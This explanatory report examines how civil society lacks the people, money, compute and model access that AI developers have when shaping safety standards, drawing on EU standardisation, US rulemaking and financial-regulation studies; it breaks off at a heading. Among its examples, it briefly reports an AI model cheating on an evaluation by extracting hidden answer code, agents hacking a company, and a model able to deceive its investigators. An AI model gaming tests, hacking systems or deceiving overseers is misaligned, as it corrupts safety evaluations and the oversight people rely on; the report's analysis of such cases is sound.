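# Technical capacity gaps between civil society and AI developers in shaping safety norms

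## Who writes AI safety norms, and what technical capacity means

An AI safety norm is a rule, standard, code or company commitment that specifies what a safe AI system or a safe developer must do. Legislatures, agencies, standards committees and AI companies write these norms. Civil society, meaning organised groups outside government and business such as NGOs, consumer bodies and trade unions, tries to influence them but starts at a disadvantage. The wording of a norm often depends on a technical claim, such as how often a model fails or what a test can detect, and the people best placed to make such claims tend to work for the companies the norm will bind. This is especially true of frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models.

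Technical capacity is the people, money, computing power, access to systems and time that a group needs to make or check a technical claim. How much a group needs depends on who drafts the norm and who makes the final decision, and both vary considerably between kinds of norms.

### Where the norms come from

- Statutes. In the European Union the European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a law, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments amend and adopt it. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, came about this way. In the United States legislators draft and vote, and the president or a state governor signs.
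- Agency rules. A legislature often passes broad wording and leaves the binding detail to an agency. The agency's staff draft the rule and its leadership decides, though a court can strike the result down.
- Harmonised standards. These are European technical standards that support an EU law. Experts on a committee draft them, national standards bodies vote on them, and the Commission decides whether they get legal effect.
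- Codes of practice. These are voluntary. Independent experts drafted the EU's code for general-purpose AI models, with comments from companies and civil society, and the Commission endorsed it. Each company chooses whether to sign.
- Company safety policies. The developer's own staff write the policy and its management adopts it. Outsiders usually have no part in this unless the company invites them.
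- Industry and international standards bodies. Specialists draft, many of them employees of large technology companies, and the members decide. In an industry consortium the members are mostly companies. In ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, they are national standards bodies.

Agency rules and harmonised standards have the most formal procedures for outsiders, so they need a closer look.

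### Notice and comment

Most binding US agency rules go through notice and comment, a procedure Congress established in 1946. Under section 553 of the law, reproduced on the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* page, an agency publishes a notice stating its legal authority and the substance of its proposal. Anyone interested may then submit written data, views or arguments, which the agency must consider before it issues the final rule. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) explains that the agency must also respond to significant comments, and that a person who believes it broke the procedure can go to court.

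Agencies have no duty to agree with the public comments they receive. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In roughly two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, the binding text did not change. The paper also describes a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. Technical comments therefore seem more likely to be considered than to change a rule.

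The law exempts grants, contracts and military matters, among other things, from notice and comment. It also lets an agency skip the procedure if it finds "good cause", which courts have read as an emergency exception. Hart-Curran and Kranz argue that the second Trump administration has stretched these exceptions. They cite the Union of Concerned Scientists (2025), which found that six science agencies issued about 31 per cent of their final rules without notice and comment between 20 January and 31 July 2025. GAO, which audits for Congress, found in *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) that between 2013 and January 2025, outside the pandemic, agencies issued between two and ten major rules a year without a prior proposal. GAO counted only major rules, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how large the change is.

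### What a harmonised standard does in law

The EU's AI Act sets general requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants. Harmonised standards turn these requirements into specifications engineers can follow. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, to write the standards for AI, and their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts them. The Commission then assesses each finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

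The citation creates a presumption of conformity. A company that follows the cited standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law unless public authorities prove otherwise, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The presumption applies only to the extent that the standard covers the legal requirement, as stated in the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 40* page. Companies may prove compliance another way, but *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) says they must then defend their own method "line by line". This gives them a strong reason to use the standard.

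The first harmonised standard for the AI Act is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and according to Digital Policy Alert it took legal effect on 14 October 2026, when the Commission's citation appeared. An amendment to the Act, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, has postponed the high-risk duties, so the presumption of conformity exists before the duties it helps companies meet.

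The European Commission leaves the technical details of standards to the committee, JTC 21. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it wrote that seven Commission officials were registered with JTC 21 as observers and counsellors, and that it has no power to interfere in a standard's technical content so long as the text fits the law. It described standardisation as "market driven and consensus-based".

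### How a consensus committee reaches a text

CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* defines consensus as general agreement with an "absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. Consensus does not require unanimity, so one stubborn participant cannot block a text forever, but a participant whom the others regard as important can delay it by continuing to object on a point of substance.

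Drafting starts in a working group. Under CEN-CENELEC's internal regulations (2026), the group's members are individual experts appointed by the national standards bodies, plus some from organisations with observer status. The convenor judges, with the group's agreement, when it has reached consensus. ISO works in a similar way, and its working groups never vote, according to its handbook for delegates (ISO, 2020). An objector probably does best to propose replacement wording the others can accept, since a bare "no" leaves the existing clause in place.

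The draft then goes to the full technical committee, where the chair must seek unanimity, then consensus. The national members decide by majority only if both fail. The enquiry follows and is the only stage open to the wider public. In Austria, anyone can comment on a draft within six weeks, and a national "mirror" committee, which shadows the European one, then discusses the comments and forwards the agreed ones, according to Austrian Standards' *European Standards (EN standards)* page. CEN requires a decision on each comment that comes out of its enquiry.

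Finally, the national members vote. In CEN, a standard passes if at least 55 per cent of the members voting approve it and their countries hold at least 65 per cent of the voting countries' total population. CENELEC requires a simple majority and 71 per cent of weighted votes. Companies and NGOs have no vote. The consumer, worker and environmental bodies that EU law recognises can file a formal Opinion, but this "does not affect the outcome of the vote", according to CEN's *Effective participation of Annex III Organizations in Standardization*.

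Under an exceptional measure described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft AI standard that does well at enquiry can skip the final vote, and comments from the enquiry are held for the next version. EN 18286 did go to a formal vote, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. But a group that first comments on a later standard at enquiry may be too late to change that version.

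### The five parts, and an NGO with an objection

Suppose that a committee like JTC 21 sends out a draft standard for testing chatbots. One clause lets a model pass if it gives a harmful answer to no more than 2 out of 100 test prompts. A consumer NGO thinks this is too lax and wants to change it. (The clause and the NGO are invented.)

First it needs people. A statistician would notice that 100 prompts is a small sample. If a model's true failure rate is $p$, and failures are independent, its chance of passing is

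$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{100}{k} p^k (1-p)^{100-k}.$$

A model that fails 4 per cent of the time, twice the apparent limit, would pass this test about 23 per cent of the time. If the developer may try again with fresh prompts and report its best result, five attempts raise the chance of at least one pass to about 73 per cent. With 1,000 prompts and a limit of 20 failures, the same model would pass a single test less than once in a thousand tries. The NGO can now propose an amendment that keeps the 2 per cent limit and fixes the test, without having tested a model itself. It also needs someone who knows the committee's drafting conventions. In a European standard, as Bisconti and Galisai explain, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation, so writing "should" by mistake would make the amendment optional.

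The NGO also needs money. To show that models on the market fail more often than the committee assumes, it would have to run each test several times, because the same model can give different outputs to the same input. Testing ten models on 1,000 prompts, five times each, produces 50,000 answers, which people or software then have to grade. Bisconti and Galisai warn that repeated full evaluation can be prohibitively expensive. Committee work costs money too. The European Commission reports that StandICT.eu, a grant programme for standards experts, has paid over €7 million to more than 900 people. That averages roughly €8,000 each, which is useful but far less than a salary.

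The NGO needs its own or rented computing power to run models with downloadable weights. Other models run on the developer's machines, and the NGO pays per query. At this scale, computing power is mostly another expense, but it becomes an obstacle in its own right for heavier work, such as retraining a model to see whether its safeguards survive.

Access is harder to buy. A public chatbot may have filters around the underlying model, so the NGO would be measuring both together, while the developer's own figures might describe the model alone. To settle whether the clause should cover the model or the filtered chatbot, the NGO needs access to the model without the filters, or at least the developer's test set and logs. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards could require companies to supply test environments in which third parties can rerun the evaluations. If the draft had such a clause,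 the NGO would need to ask the developer for less.

Taking part in standard-setting also takes time. CEN and CENELEC founded JTC 21 in June 2021 and published the first AI Act standard five years later. Under their regulations, working documents should stay within the cooperating bodies, so an NGO outside the committee may first see a draft when the enquiry opens, with weeks to respond. ANEC, the European consumer body for standards, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. Few groups have the resources to do this. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed a small number of experts, including members of JTC 21's own working groups, for *Inclusive AI governance* (2023). Most saw prohibitive barriers to meaningful participation by civil society, including the time commitment, the opacity of the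 process and the dominance of industry voices.

### Which gap is it?

If the NGO misses the sample-size problem because nobody on its staff knows statistics, it has a knowledge gap, which it can close by hiring or borrowing a statistician or by training its staff. If it knows which tests to run but cannot pay for them, it needs money rather than training, either from a grant or from intervenor compensation, a scheme that repays public-interest groups for the cost of taking part in regulatory proceedings. If a developer refuses to open its model, the NGO needs a legal right to test it or a standard that obliges the company to cooperate.

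Suppose the NGO has all of this and wins the argument about sample size. It still wants the limit at 0.5 per cent, the companies taking part want 2 per cent, and the NGO has no vote. This is a gap in political power, and closing it takes allies among the national members or moving the decision to another body.

It is not clear that a committee should choose that number at all. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that the Commission's own guidance treats the maximum permissible exposure to a hazard as a political choice for lawmakers. The EU's law on recreational boats, for instance, sets noise limits in decibels. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act instead required "acceptable" risk and an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which in the institute's view hands political decisions to standards bodies. Bisconti and Galisai object to general thresholds because a miss rate that is tolerable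 in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They want general standards to fix the methods and sector-specific standards to fix the numbers. Either argument would help the NGO get the 2 per cent out of the draft. Under the institute's approach, a parliament would choose the number and the NGO could campaign over it, whereas Bisconti and Galisai would leave it to another committee of specialists, where the NGO would need its statistician again.

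Three terms describe ways the process can go wrong. Regulatory capture means steering regulation away from the public interest and towards the interests of a regulated industry or another special interest group. Information capture means gaining control of a decision by supplying large amounts of complex technical information, as when well-resourced participants submit more than anyone else can check. Cognitive capture happens when a regulator or advocate adopts the assumptions and priorities of an industry or funder without bribery or pressure.

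Cognitive capture complicates the remedies for the knowledge gap, because people who understand model testing have often learned it in the industry or with a funder's money. Suppose the NGO's new statistician argues only about the number of prompts and stops arguing about the 2 per cent. She may be choosing the argument she can win, or she may have come to find 2 per cent reasonable because everyone she works with does. An outsider would find it hard to tell which.

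## How large the gap is in AI: people, money, compute and access

The NGO in the last section's example would struggle to hire its statistician, because AI companies want the same people.

### People and pay

METR, a California nonprofit, tests what AI agents can do and whether their developers might lose control of them. It is among the most influential testers outside the companies and lists 25 technical staff. Its founder, Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, told Business Insider in the summer of 2026 that she could raise enough money but couldn't find enough people. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interview, gives METR's total staff as 35 and its highest advertised salary as $503,000.

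Companies rarely publish the size of their safety teams, so a direct comparison is difficult. According to the same article, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter in July 2026 warning that AI may already be developing faster than people can control. That is about 37 signatories for each METR employee. The signatories are not necessarily safety researchers, but their number gives a rough idea of how many people inside the labs know the technology and worry about it.

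METR pays so much because it competes with the labs for staff. Barnes has written on the Effective Altruism Forum that the "skyrocketing comp" at AI companies makes METR's recruiting depend partly on its fundraising. Most NGOs could not come close to matching this pay. The average StandICT.eu grant for standards experts, about €8,000, would pay a METR researcher at the top rate for roughly a week. METR's operating budget was around $8.2 million in 2025, according to Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, a profile on a fundraising database. That would cover 16 salaries at the top rate and leave nothing for other expenses, so METR has probably grown since. GiveRadar's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research*, which draws on tax filings, gives annual revenue of $14 million.

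Barnes's complaint therefore applies to a small group of well-funded specialists. A trade union or a consumer body runs out of money before it runs out of candidates to hire.

### Lobbyists and budgets

*Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the US consumer group Public Citizen, counts the federal lobbyists whose disclosures to the House of Representatives mention AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres. There were 3,570 in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists, up from 1,332 in 2022. Since many lobbyists work for several clients, the report also counts each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Companies and their trade groups had 5,016 of the 6,110 pairings in 2025, or 82 per cent. Unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients had the remaining 1,094.

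Microsoft had 63 lobbyists working on AI issues and Meta had 55, each more than twice the size of METR's technical staff. The biggest lobbying operations belong to older technology companies and to general business groups such as the US Chamber of Commerce, which had 91. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the report's list of the largest clients, all of which had at least 28 lobbyists.

These numbers measure presence in Washington and are weak evidence of technical knowledge. A lobbyist who mentioned AI once in a filing about hospital funding counts as much as one who worked on nothing else. The search also misses people who lobbied on data centres but wrote "energy infrastructure". The clients in the 5,016 corporate relationships don't all want the same policies, since a hospital association that buys AI systems may well want stricter testing than the company selling them. Public Citizen campaigns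 for AI regulation, but its data come from public filings, which anyone can search again.

Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026). That is about 16 times METR's budget for the year. Some NGOs are catching up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, received a single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026, after receiving $600,000 for computing in July, according to its *Funders* page. Grants this large go to AI specialists, so the gap between Epoch AI and an ordinary consumer group may now be as wide as the gap between Epoch AI and a company's policy department.

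### What one serious evaluation costs

Suppose an NGO with an annual budget of $1 million wants to check a developer's claim that its new model cannot do AI research on its own. OpenAI's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of ability, so the claim could matter a lot.

PaperBench tests whether an AI agent can replicate 20 published machine-learning papers from scratch, and a second model grades the attempts. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, puts the total cost at about $9,500 for all 20 papers. That includes $400 of model use and $66 of grading per paper, plus rented processors.

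One run isn't enough to test an agent, because results vary between runs. The article cites a customer-service test on which performance fell from 60 per cent on a single run to 25 per cent when the agent had to be consistent over eight. This variation can also hide a dangerous ability. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task one time in five, a single run misses the ability 80 per cent of the time, and eight independent runs all miss it about 17 per cent of the time ($0.8^8 \approx 0.17$).

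| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 20 papers, with grading and processors | $9,500 |
| Eight runs | same price each time | $76,000 |
| Staff | two specialists for three months, each at $150,000 a year | $75,000 |
| Total | one model, one test | $151,000 |

The evaluation would cost 15 per cent of the NGO's annual budget, a sum equal to less than 2 per cent of METR's 2025 budget. Testing the developer's previous model as well, to see whether the new one is better, would cost another $76,000. If the NGO had to pay METR's top salary, the staff cost alone would rise to about $250,000. The NGO would have to pay these costs again to evaluate the next model.

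The price per run is the weakest assumption because it comes from o1, an OpenAI model released in 2024. More recent runs have cost both more and less. In *AutoformBench* (2026), running nine models once each through 341 mathematics tasks cost $125,606, an average of nearly $14,000 per model, and failed attempts accounted for 62 per cent of that. In *EarthVerse* (2026), a test of scientific agents, one run of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost $3,272.

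Building a new test can cost more than running one. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that a client wanted a harder version of a cybersecurity test, using unpublished software flaws. He would have to buy information about them on the exploit market, at $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw. At the top price, ten flaws would use up the $1 million NGO's entire budget.

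Testing a given capability gets cheaper over time. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, while a thorough evaluation of current capabilities costs millions annually. An NGO that waits a year could probably afford the test, but by then a standards committee may have finished its standard, and many more people will be able to use the capability.

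### Where testing is cheap

Some safety questions don't need an agent working for hours. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) reports a cost of $5.35 for 16,564 calls to eight mostly small models, in an experiment on how they make rule-based decisions. At that rate, the chatbot test in the last section, with 50,000 answers, would cost about $16 before grading. At the $50 per million tokens (word fragments) that *EarthVerse* lists for Claude Fable 5, answers of the same length would cost about $1,400. An ordinary NGO can afford either, so the compute gap is small for questions about what a chatbot says.

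According to Hugging Face, researchers have cut the computing needed for question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. The best reduction for agent benchmarks is a factor of 2 to 3.5, and no general method exists for tests in which the agent trains other models.

Models with downloadable weights are often much cheaper to test. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimates that one difficult agent test cost $1,265 on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and $9 on DeepSeek-R1, whose weights are public. Testers can also run open-weight models without asking anyone for access. Of the 15 evaluation reports in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, three had no company involvement, and all three were on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. But results for DeepSeek don't show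 what Claude or GPT can do, so an NGO that doubts a claim about either of those models has to pay to test it.

Subscriptions can lower that price. *FutureSim* (2026) ran GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.6 through coding plans of roughly $220 a month and estimates that paying by use might have cost ten times as much. But a subscription gives the tester the model inside the provider's agent tool, which works for only some questions.

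Universities can share the cost of testing. Princeton University's *HAL*, a public leaderboard for AI agents, has collected 26,597 runs that NGOs can consult for free. But one sweep of nine models through nine benchmarks cost about $40,000, and Hugging Face estimates that eight runs of each would cost $320,000. Princeton has paused adding new models while it works on reliability. *The Price of Progress* (2025) argues that such costs make independent benchmarking prohibitively expensive for academics and have favoured private firms with the capital to do it. Hugging Face proposes that testers publish full records in a common format, so that the next group doesn't pay for the same runs again. This would help NGOs with models that someone has already tested well, but not with newly released ones.

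AI companies also provide free computing. METR takes no money from them but uses a significant amount of free tokens. This closes much of METR's compute gap, but the companies then supply part of the resources for their own testing.

### AI assistants as experts

A current AI assistant can do much of the work the invented NGO needed its statistician for. It can calculate how often a bad model passes a 100-prompt test, write the code to run 1,000 prompts instead, and draft the amendment. It can also do research. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen used Claude Opus 4.6 to collect published information on how long outside testers had each model before release, then checked parts of it by hand. The resulting list is useful, but it comes with a warning to check the original sources before relying on it.

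That warning describes the main limit. Someone at the NGO still has to suspect that the sample size matters and notice when the assistant gets something wrong. Developers have assistants too, so the tool does more to help an NGO reach a basic standard than to help it match a company's specialists. An assistant also can't report a developer's unpublished test results.

A small NGO that asks a developer's chatbot to review the same developer's safety claims risks being misled by it. METR faced a more serious version of this risk in August 2026, when it investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents had hacked the company Hugging Face. The security blogger Ottenheimer (2026), a harsh critic of METR, points out in *METR DFIR Role* that its investigators used about $400,000 of donated OpenAI credits to run an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. By his account, METR admits in its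 report that its investigators were not robust to deception by that model.

### What outsiders can see, and what they may publish

Anyone can test a model through a public chatbot or a paid API, the interface that lets other software use the model. Companies don't choose these testers, who can usually publish what they find but see only what customers see. Researcher-access programmes typically add free credits for applicants the company approves.

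Pre-release testing gives evaluators deeper access. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without safeguards) and the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. The NGO in the last section needed a version without safeguards to test the model separately from its filters.

Depth mattered here because the model cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither number robust, but a tester who missed the cheating could have published a figure close to the second.

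The company chooses who gets this access and can withdraw it. "You have to stay on their good side," the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios. Testers also told Axios that they sometimes get days instead of weeks and often share one connection with a cap on use. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks. On miclchen's list, which covers only published durations and so may not be representative, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, declined to give a formal assessment of that model because it would have needed much longer to develop the experiments.

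Testers' contracts determine what they may publish. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. METR says both sides understood the review to be about confidential information, and that METR changed no conclusions as a result. It also says OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

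METR got better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and had no right to approve the public report. They could, however, redact their own non-public information, and they could leave the project silently before approving any of that information for release. METR also admits that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. These concessions are modest, and METR deserves credit for listing them, but they show how dependence on access can affect a report that no company can veto.

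The terms for the Hugging Face investigation were similar. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three outsiders worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, and OpenAI made no unmarked redactions that were important to their conclusions. Ottenheimer objects that OpenAI selected the transcripts for the first two visits and that the authors took its feedback on "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone".

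Outside review can still have some effect. METR (2026) published two versions of its review of an Anthropic risk report, the second anticipating revisions that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report. But little of what such reviewers learn reaches other NGOs. At METR's strictest confidentiality level, even the developer's name stays with the researchers directly involved (METR, 2026).

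Apollo Research (2026) warns that without deeper access, outside evaluators and governments may soon find it hard to verify safety claims about loss of control. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes legal safe harbours for people who test models in good faith, follow disclosed rules, report flaws responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information. Companies could already offer much the same protection by contract if they published testing permissions and promised not to retaliate. Either approach would let an NGO probe a public chatbot with less fear of losing its account or being sued, but neither would give it deeper access to the model. The proposal also leaves disputes over whether a tester met the conditions to be settled afterwards, so a small group might still need a lawyer.

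Audit laws would go further. Illinois passed one in July 2026 that measures companies against their own safety promises, according to *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026). A Massachusetts bill, still in the legislature in mid-November, would add independent risk evaluations roughly every four months and give auditors advance access to models. Irwin reports that too few people have the skills to do these audits. The access would go to the auditors, so a consumer NGO would benefit only as far as the law lets it read their findings.

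## Finance: what technical comments and expert seats achieve

Few AI safety norms are finished, so it is too early to measure how much civil society's technical work changes them. Financial regulation has a longer record. After the 2008 crisis, the United States and the EU rewrote many of their rules for banks and markets, a highly technical subject that the industry understood better than anyone else. Researchers have since compared what each side asked for with what it got.

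### Who writes to the regulators

The main American law, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, had more than 300 provisions authorising agencies to write new rules, and the agencies sought public comments on their drafts. For the draft paper *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking*, Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues (2024) collected 264,709 of these comments from 239 rulemakings by seven agencies between 2010 and 2018. They matched 52,672 comments to 5,869 organisations whose wealth they could look up, and compared those organisations with similar ones that had not commented.

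About 12 per cent of commercial banks commented at least once, against 2 per cent of credit unions and 0.2 per cent of non-profits other than industry associations. The non-profit figure is so low partly because the data cover non-profits of every kind, and most have no reason to write about bank regulation. Comparisons within one type of organisation are more informative. The average credit union that commented had $675 million in assets, compared with $183 million for the average one that didn't. Non-profits that commented were about eleven times as wealthy as those that didn't.

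### Counting shared words

Carpenter and colleagues counted shared words to see whose comments affected final rules. Their program removes text from the final rule that was already in the proposal, then finds strings of ten or more words that appear in both the remaining text and a comment. Strings that long rarely match by chance. A comment's score is the number of words in its matching strings, which the researchers treat as a measure of lobbying success. The highest score, 10,131 words, went to a letter from the US Chamber of Commerce and others about rewards for whistleblowers. The letter came with a marked-up copy of the agency's draft, and the agency adopted several of the changes.

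A comment's sophistication was also measured by counting its legal citations and the terms it used from a dictionary of finance and banking. Across 9,035 comments, each extra technical term was associated with 0.088 more words in the final rule, and each extra citation with 13.698 more.

Suppose two consumer groups comment on the same rule, and the second letter has 350 more technical terms and 15 more legal citations. The model predicts that it will share

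$$0.088 \times 350 + 13.698 \times 15 = 30.8 + 205.5 \approx 236$$

more words with the final rule, or about half a page. Nearly nine-tenths of the difference comes from the 15 citations, which a lawyer could add fairly quickly.

The evidence does not establish that citations are an easy way to gain influence. Another model, fitted only to listed companies, controls for their size and political spending. In it, each citation is associated with only about 3.5 more words, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and each technical term with 0.109 more words. On those figures the two letters would differ by about 91 words, but the 53 words attributed to citations might really be zero.

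Both models describe correlations. A longer letter has more technical terms and also more phrases that could match. An organisation that can redraft a rule clause by clause probably has other advantages, such as lawyers the agency already knows. The count of technical terms includes attachments. One bank sent a four-page comment with 112 pages of attachments, of which 105 were the agency's own proposal, and the proposal's jargon counted as the bank's sophistication. The program did exclude those pages when it looked for matching phrases. The agency and the commenter may also sometimes have copied the same third document.

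### Does wealth work through expertise?

Wealthier companies had higher scores. Carpenter and colleagues used mediation analysis to test whether this was because these companies wrote better comments or because they spent more on politics. The method splits the link between wealth and success into a part that runs through an intermediate step, such as technical language, and a part that doesn't. To estimate the first part, the researchers measure how much technical language rises with company size, then how much success rises with technical language among companies of the same size.

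The researchers found that an extra $10 billion of market value is associated with about 67 more technical terms, and 67 more terms with about seven more words in the final rule. That effect is small, but nearly as large as the whole link between wealth and success. Legal citations also accounted for a large share of the link. The researchers tested each step separately, so the two shares overlap and can't be added together. Campaign donations and lobbying expenditure accounted for little, and neither result was statistically significant.

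This is encouraging for NGOs, since expertise is easier to borrow than a lobbying budget. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that giving poorer organisations legal and technical help may reduce the inequality. But the test covers only listed companies, with 237 observations, and assumes that wealth affects success in no other way, which the researchers think unlikely. For non-profits, they found a "less clear" link between wealth and success, and the number of volunteers a non-profit had did not predict its score. Political spending may also matter before an agency publishes its draft.

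So the study provides good evidence that technical comments help companies, but much weaker evidence that they help NGOs. One of its highest-scoring commenters, however, was a volunteer group.

### Occupy the SEC and the Volcker rule

Occupy the SEC grew out of the 2011 Occupy Wall Street protests and took its name from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US securities markets. Its volunteers included people who had worked in finance. The group targeted the Volcker rule, the part of Dodd-Frank that bars banks from trading for their own profit and limits their investments in hedge funds and private equity funds. In January 2012 it sent a 325-page comment to four agencies, and in April it sent a 340-page version to a fifth. Each scored more than 7,300 words.

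Carpenter and colleagues set parts of the letter beside the proposed and final rules:

| Subject | The letter | Proposed rule | Final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a loan, which the rule treats more leniently | Exclude loans that banks trade for changes in market value | Any loan, lease, extension of credit or receivable | The same, unless it is a security or derivative |
| The unit of a bank that must meet the trading limits | A large "trading unit" could combine unrelated desks and hide banned trading | A "trading unit", which could be a desk or another organisational unit | The trading desk, defined as the smallest unit that trades for the bank |
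| Employees' personal investments in the bank's funds | Count all of them as the bank's own, whatever the source of the money | No mention in the section on investment limits | Count them only if the bank financed them |

The first two changes favoured the group's position. It had asked the agencies to delete two provisions on loans or, failing that, to exclude certain swaps and short-term financing deals by name. They excluded all securities and derivatives instead, after noting the group's argument about what Congress had intended. On trading desks, the agencies cited the group's warning in a footnote and dropped the reference to other organisational units, because it would have given banks too much discretion.

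On the third point, Occupy the SEC got much less than the researchers suggest. They write that the SEC extended the rule to employees "exactly as the commenter suggested", but their own appendix contradicts this. If a trader invests $1 million in her bank's fund, the final rule counts the money towards the bank's limit only if the bank lent it to her for that purpose. Occupy the SEC wanted her own savings counted too. The agencies also wrote that they were retaining a requirement, which suggests they thought it was already there. The researchers suspect that the agencies were playing down a change, but accept that they may have meant to cover employees all along.

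This also exposes a flaw in the scoring method, which can give a commenter a high score for a request that the agency mostly turned down. The program searches the preamble, where an agency explains its rule, as well as the binding text. The group's phrase about counting employee investments "regardless of the source of funds" entered the final document because the agencies summarised the request in the preamble before adopting something narrower.

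Other commenters may have made the same two points that succeeded, so the group can't claim all the credit. Still, two binding definitions in a rule that large banks cared about a great deal moved in the direction the group had argued for. The group avoided the hiring problem because its experts were unpaid volunteers. The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter in July 2026 would be obvious recruits for a similar effort on AI, if their contracts allowed it.

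### Agreement with the SEC, before and after comments

A second study avoids the problem of quoted requests by comparing positions instead of words. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?* summarises a working paper by three business-school researchers, who used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to read more than 65,000 letters on 417 rules that the SEC proposed between 1995 and 2024. The SEC asks the public specific questions about its proposals, and the model matched each answer to its question. This produced about 395,000 positions, which the researchers compared with the SEC's text before and after the comment period.

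Firms agreed with the draft 64 per cent of the time, and retail investors, individuals who invest their own money, 39 per cent. Part of this gap could arise because the two groups answer different questions. Among answers to the same question, firms were still 7.9 percentage points more likely than the average writer to agree with the draft, and retail investors were 7.1 points less likely.

The SEC writes the draft before the letters arrive, so the letters can't have caused this agreement. Either firms influenced the SEC earlier or its staff already saw things as firms do. The study found some support for the first explanation. Firms that met SEC officials were about 7.2 points more likely to agree with proposals, and the few retail investors who got meetings had an even larger advantage. About 15 per cent of firms' answers came from firms that had a meeting, against 1 per cent for retail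 investors. But firms that get meetings may differ from other firms, so the meetings may not be the cause of the agreement.

For proposals the SEC adopted, firms' advantage shrank to about 1.2 points, and retail investors were slightly less likely than average to agree with the proposal. When the SEC dropped a proposal, retail investors were about 7 points more likely than average to be on the winning side, while firms were 8.8 points less likely. The study's explanation is that rewriting a proposal is slow and legally risky, so the SEC often finds it easier to drop one when commenters object strongly.

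This kind of influence is of limited use to an NGO that wants a stricter safety rule. Stopping a proposal usually leaves the existing rules in place, which helps only if the proposal would have weakened a protection. In AI, dropping a proposal would often leave no rules at all, because none existed before.

Experts, including academics, auditors and lawyers, had less influence than their reputation would suggest. The SEC cited their letters far more often than it followed their positions. The researchers think the agency uses expert letters to explain its decisions, even when the experts wanted something else. This fits Love's finding, described earlier, that agencies often cite a comment without changing the binding text. An NGO that counts its citations in a final rule may therefore overestimate its influence.

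When at least 80 per cent of experts took one side of a question and at least 80 per cent of retail investors took the other, the outcome moved away from both groups and closer to firms. Agreement within a group helped firms and experts get proposals adopted, but among retail investors it was associated with proposals being dropped. Firms that commented through an association were about 5 points more likely to agree with proposals and 2.5 points more likely to agree with adopted rules.

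The study measures agreement, and the researchers say it doesn't show that letters caused the outcomes. They also don't claim that the SEC is captured, since an agency that often sides with firms may have good reasons. The study's classifications come from a language model, which will have made errors on some letters.

### Balanced seats, unequal expertise

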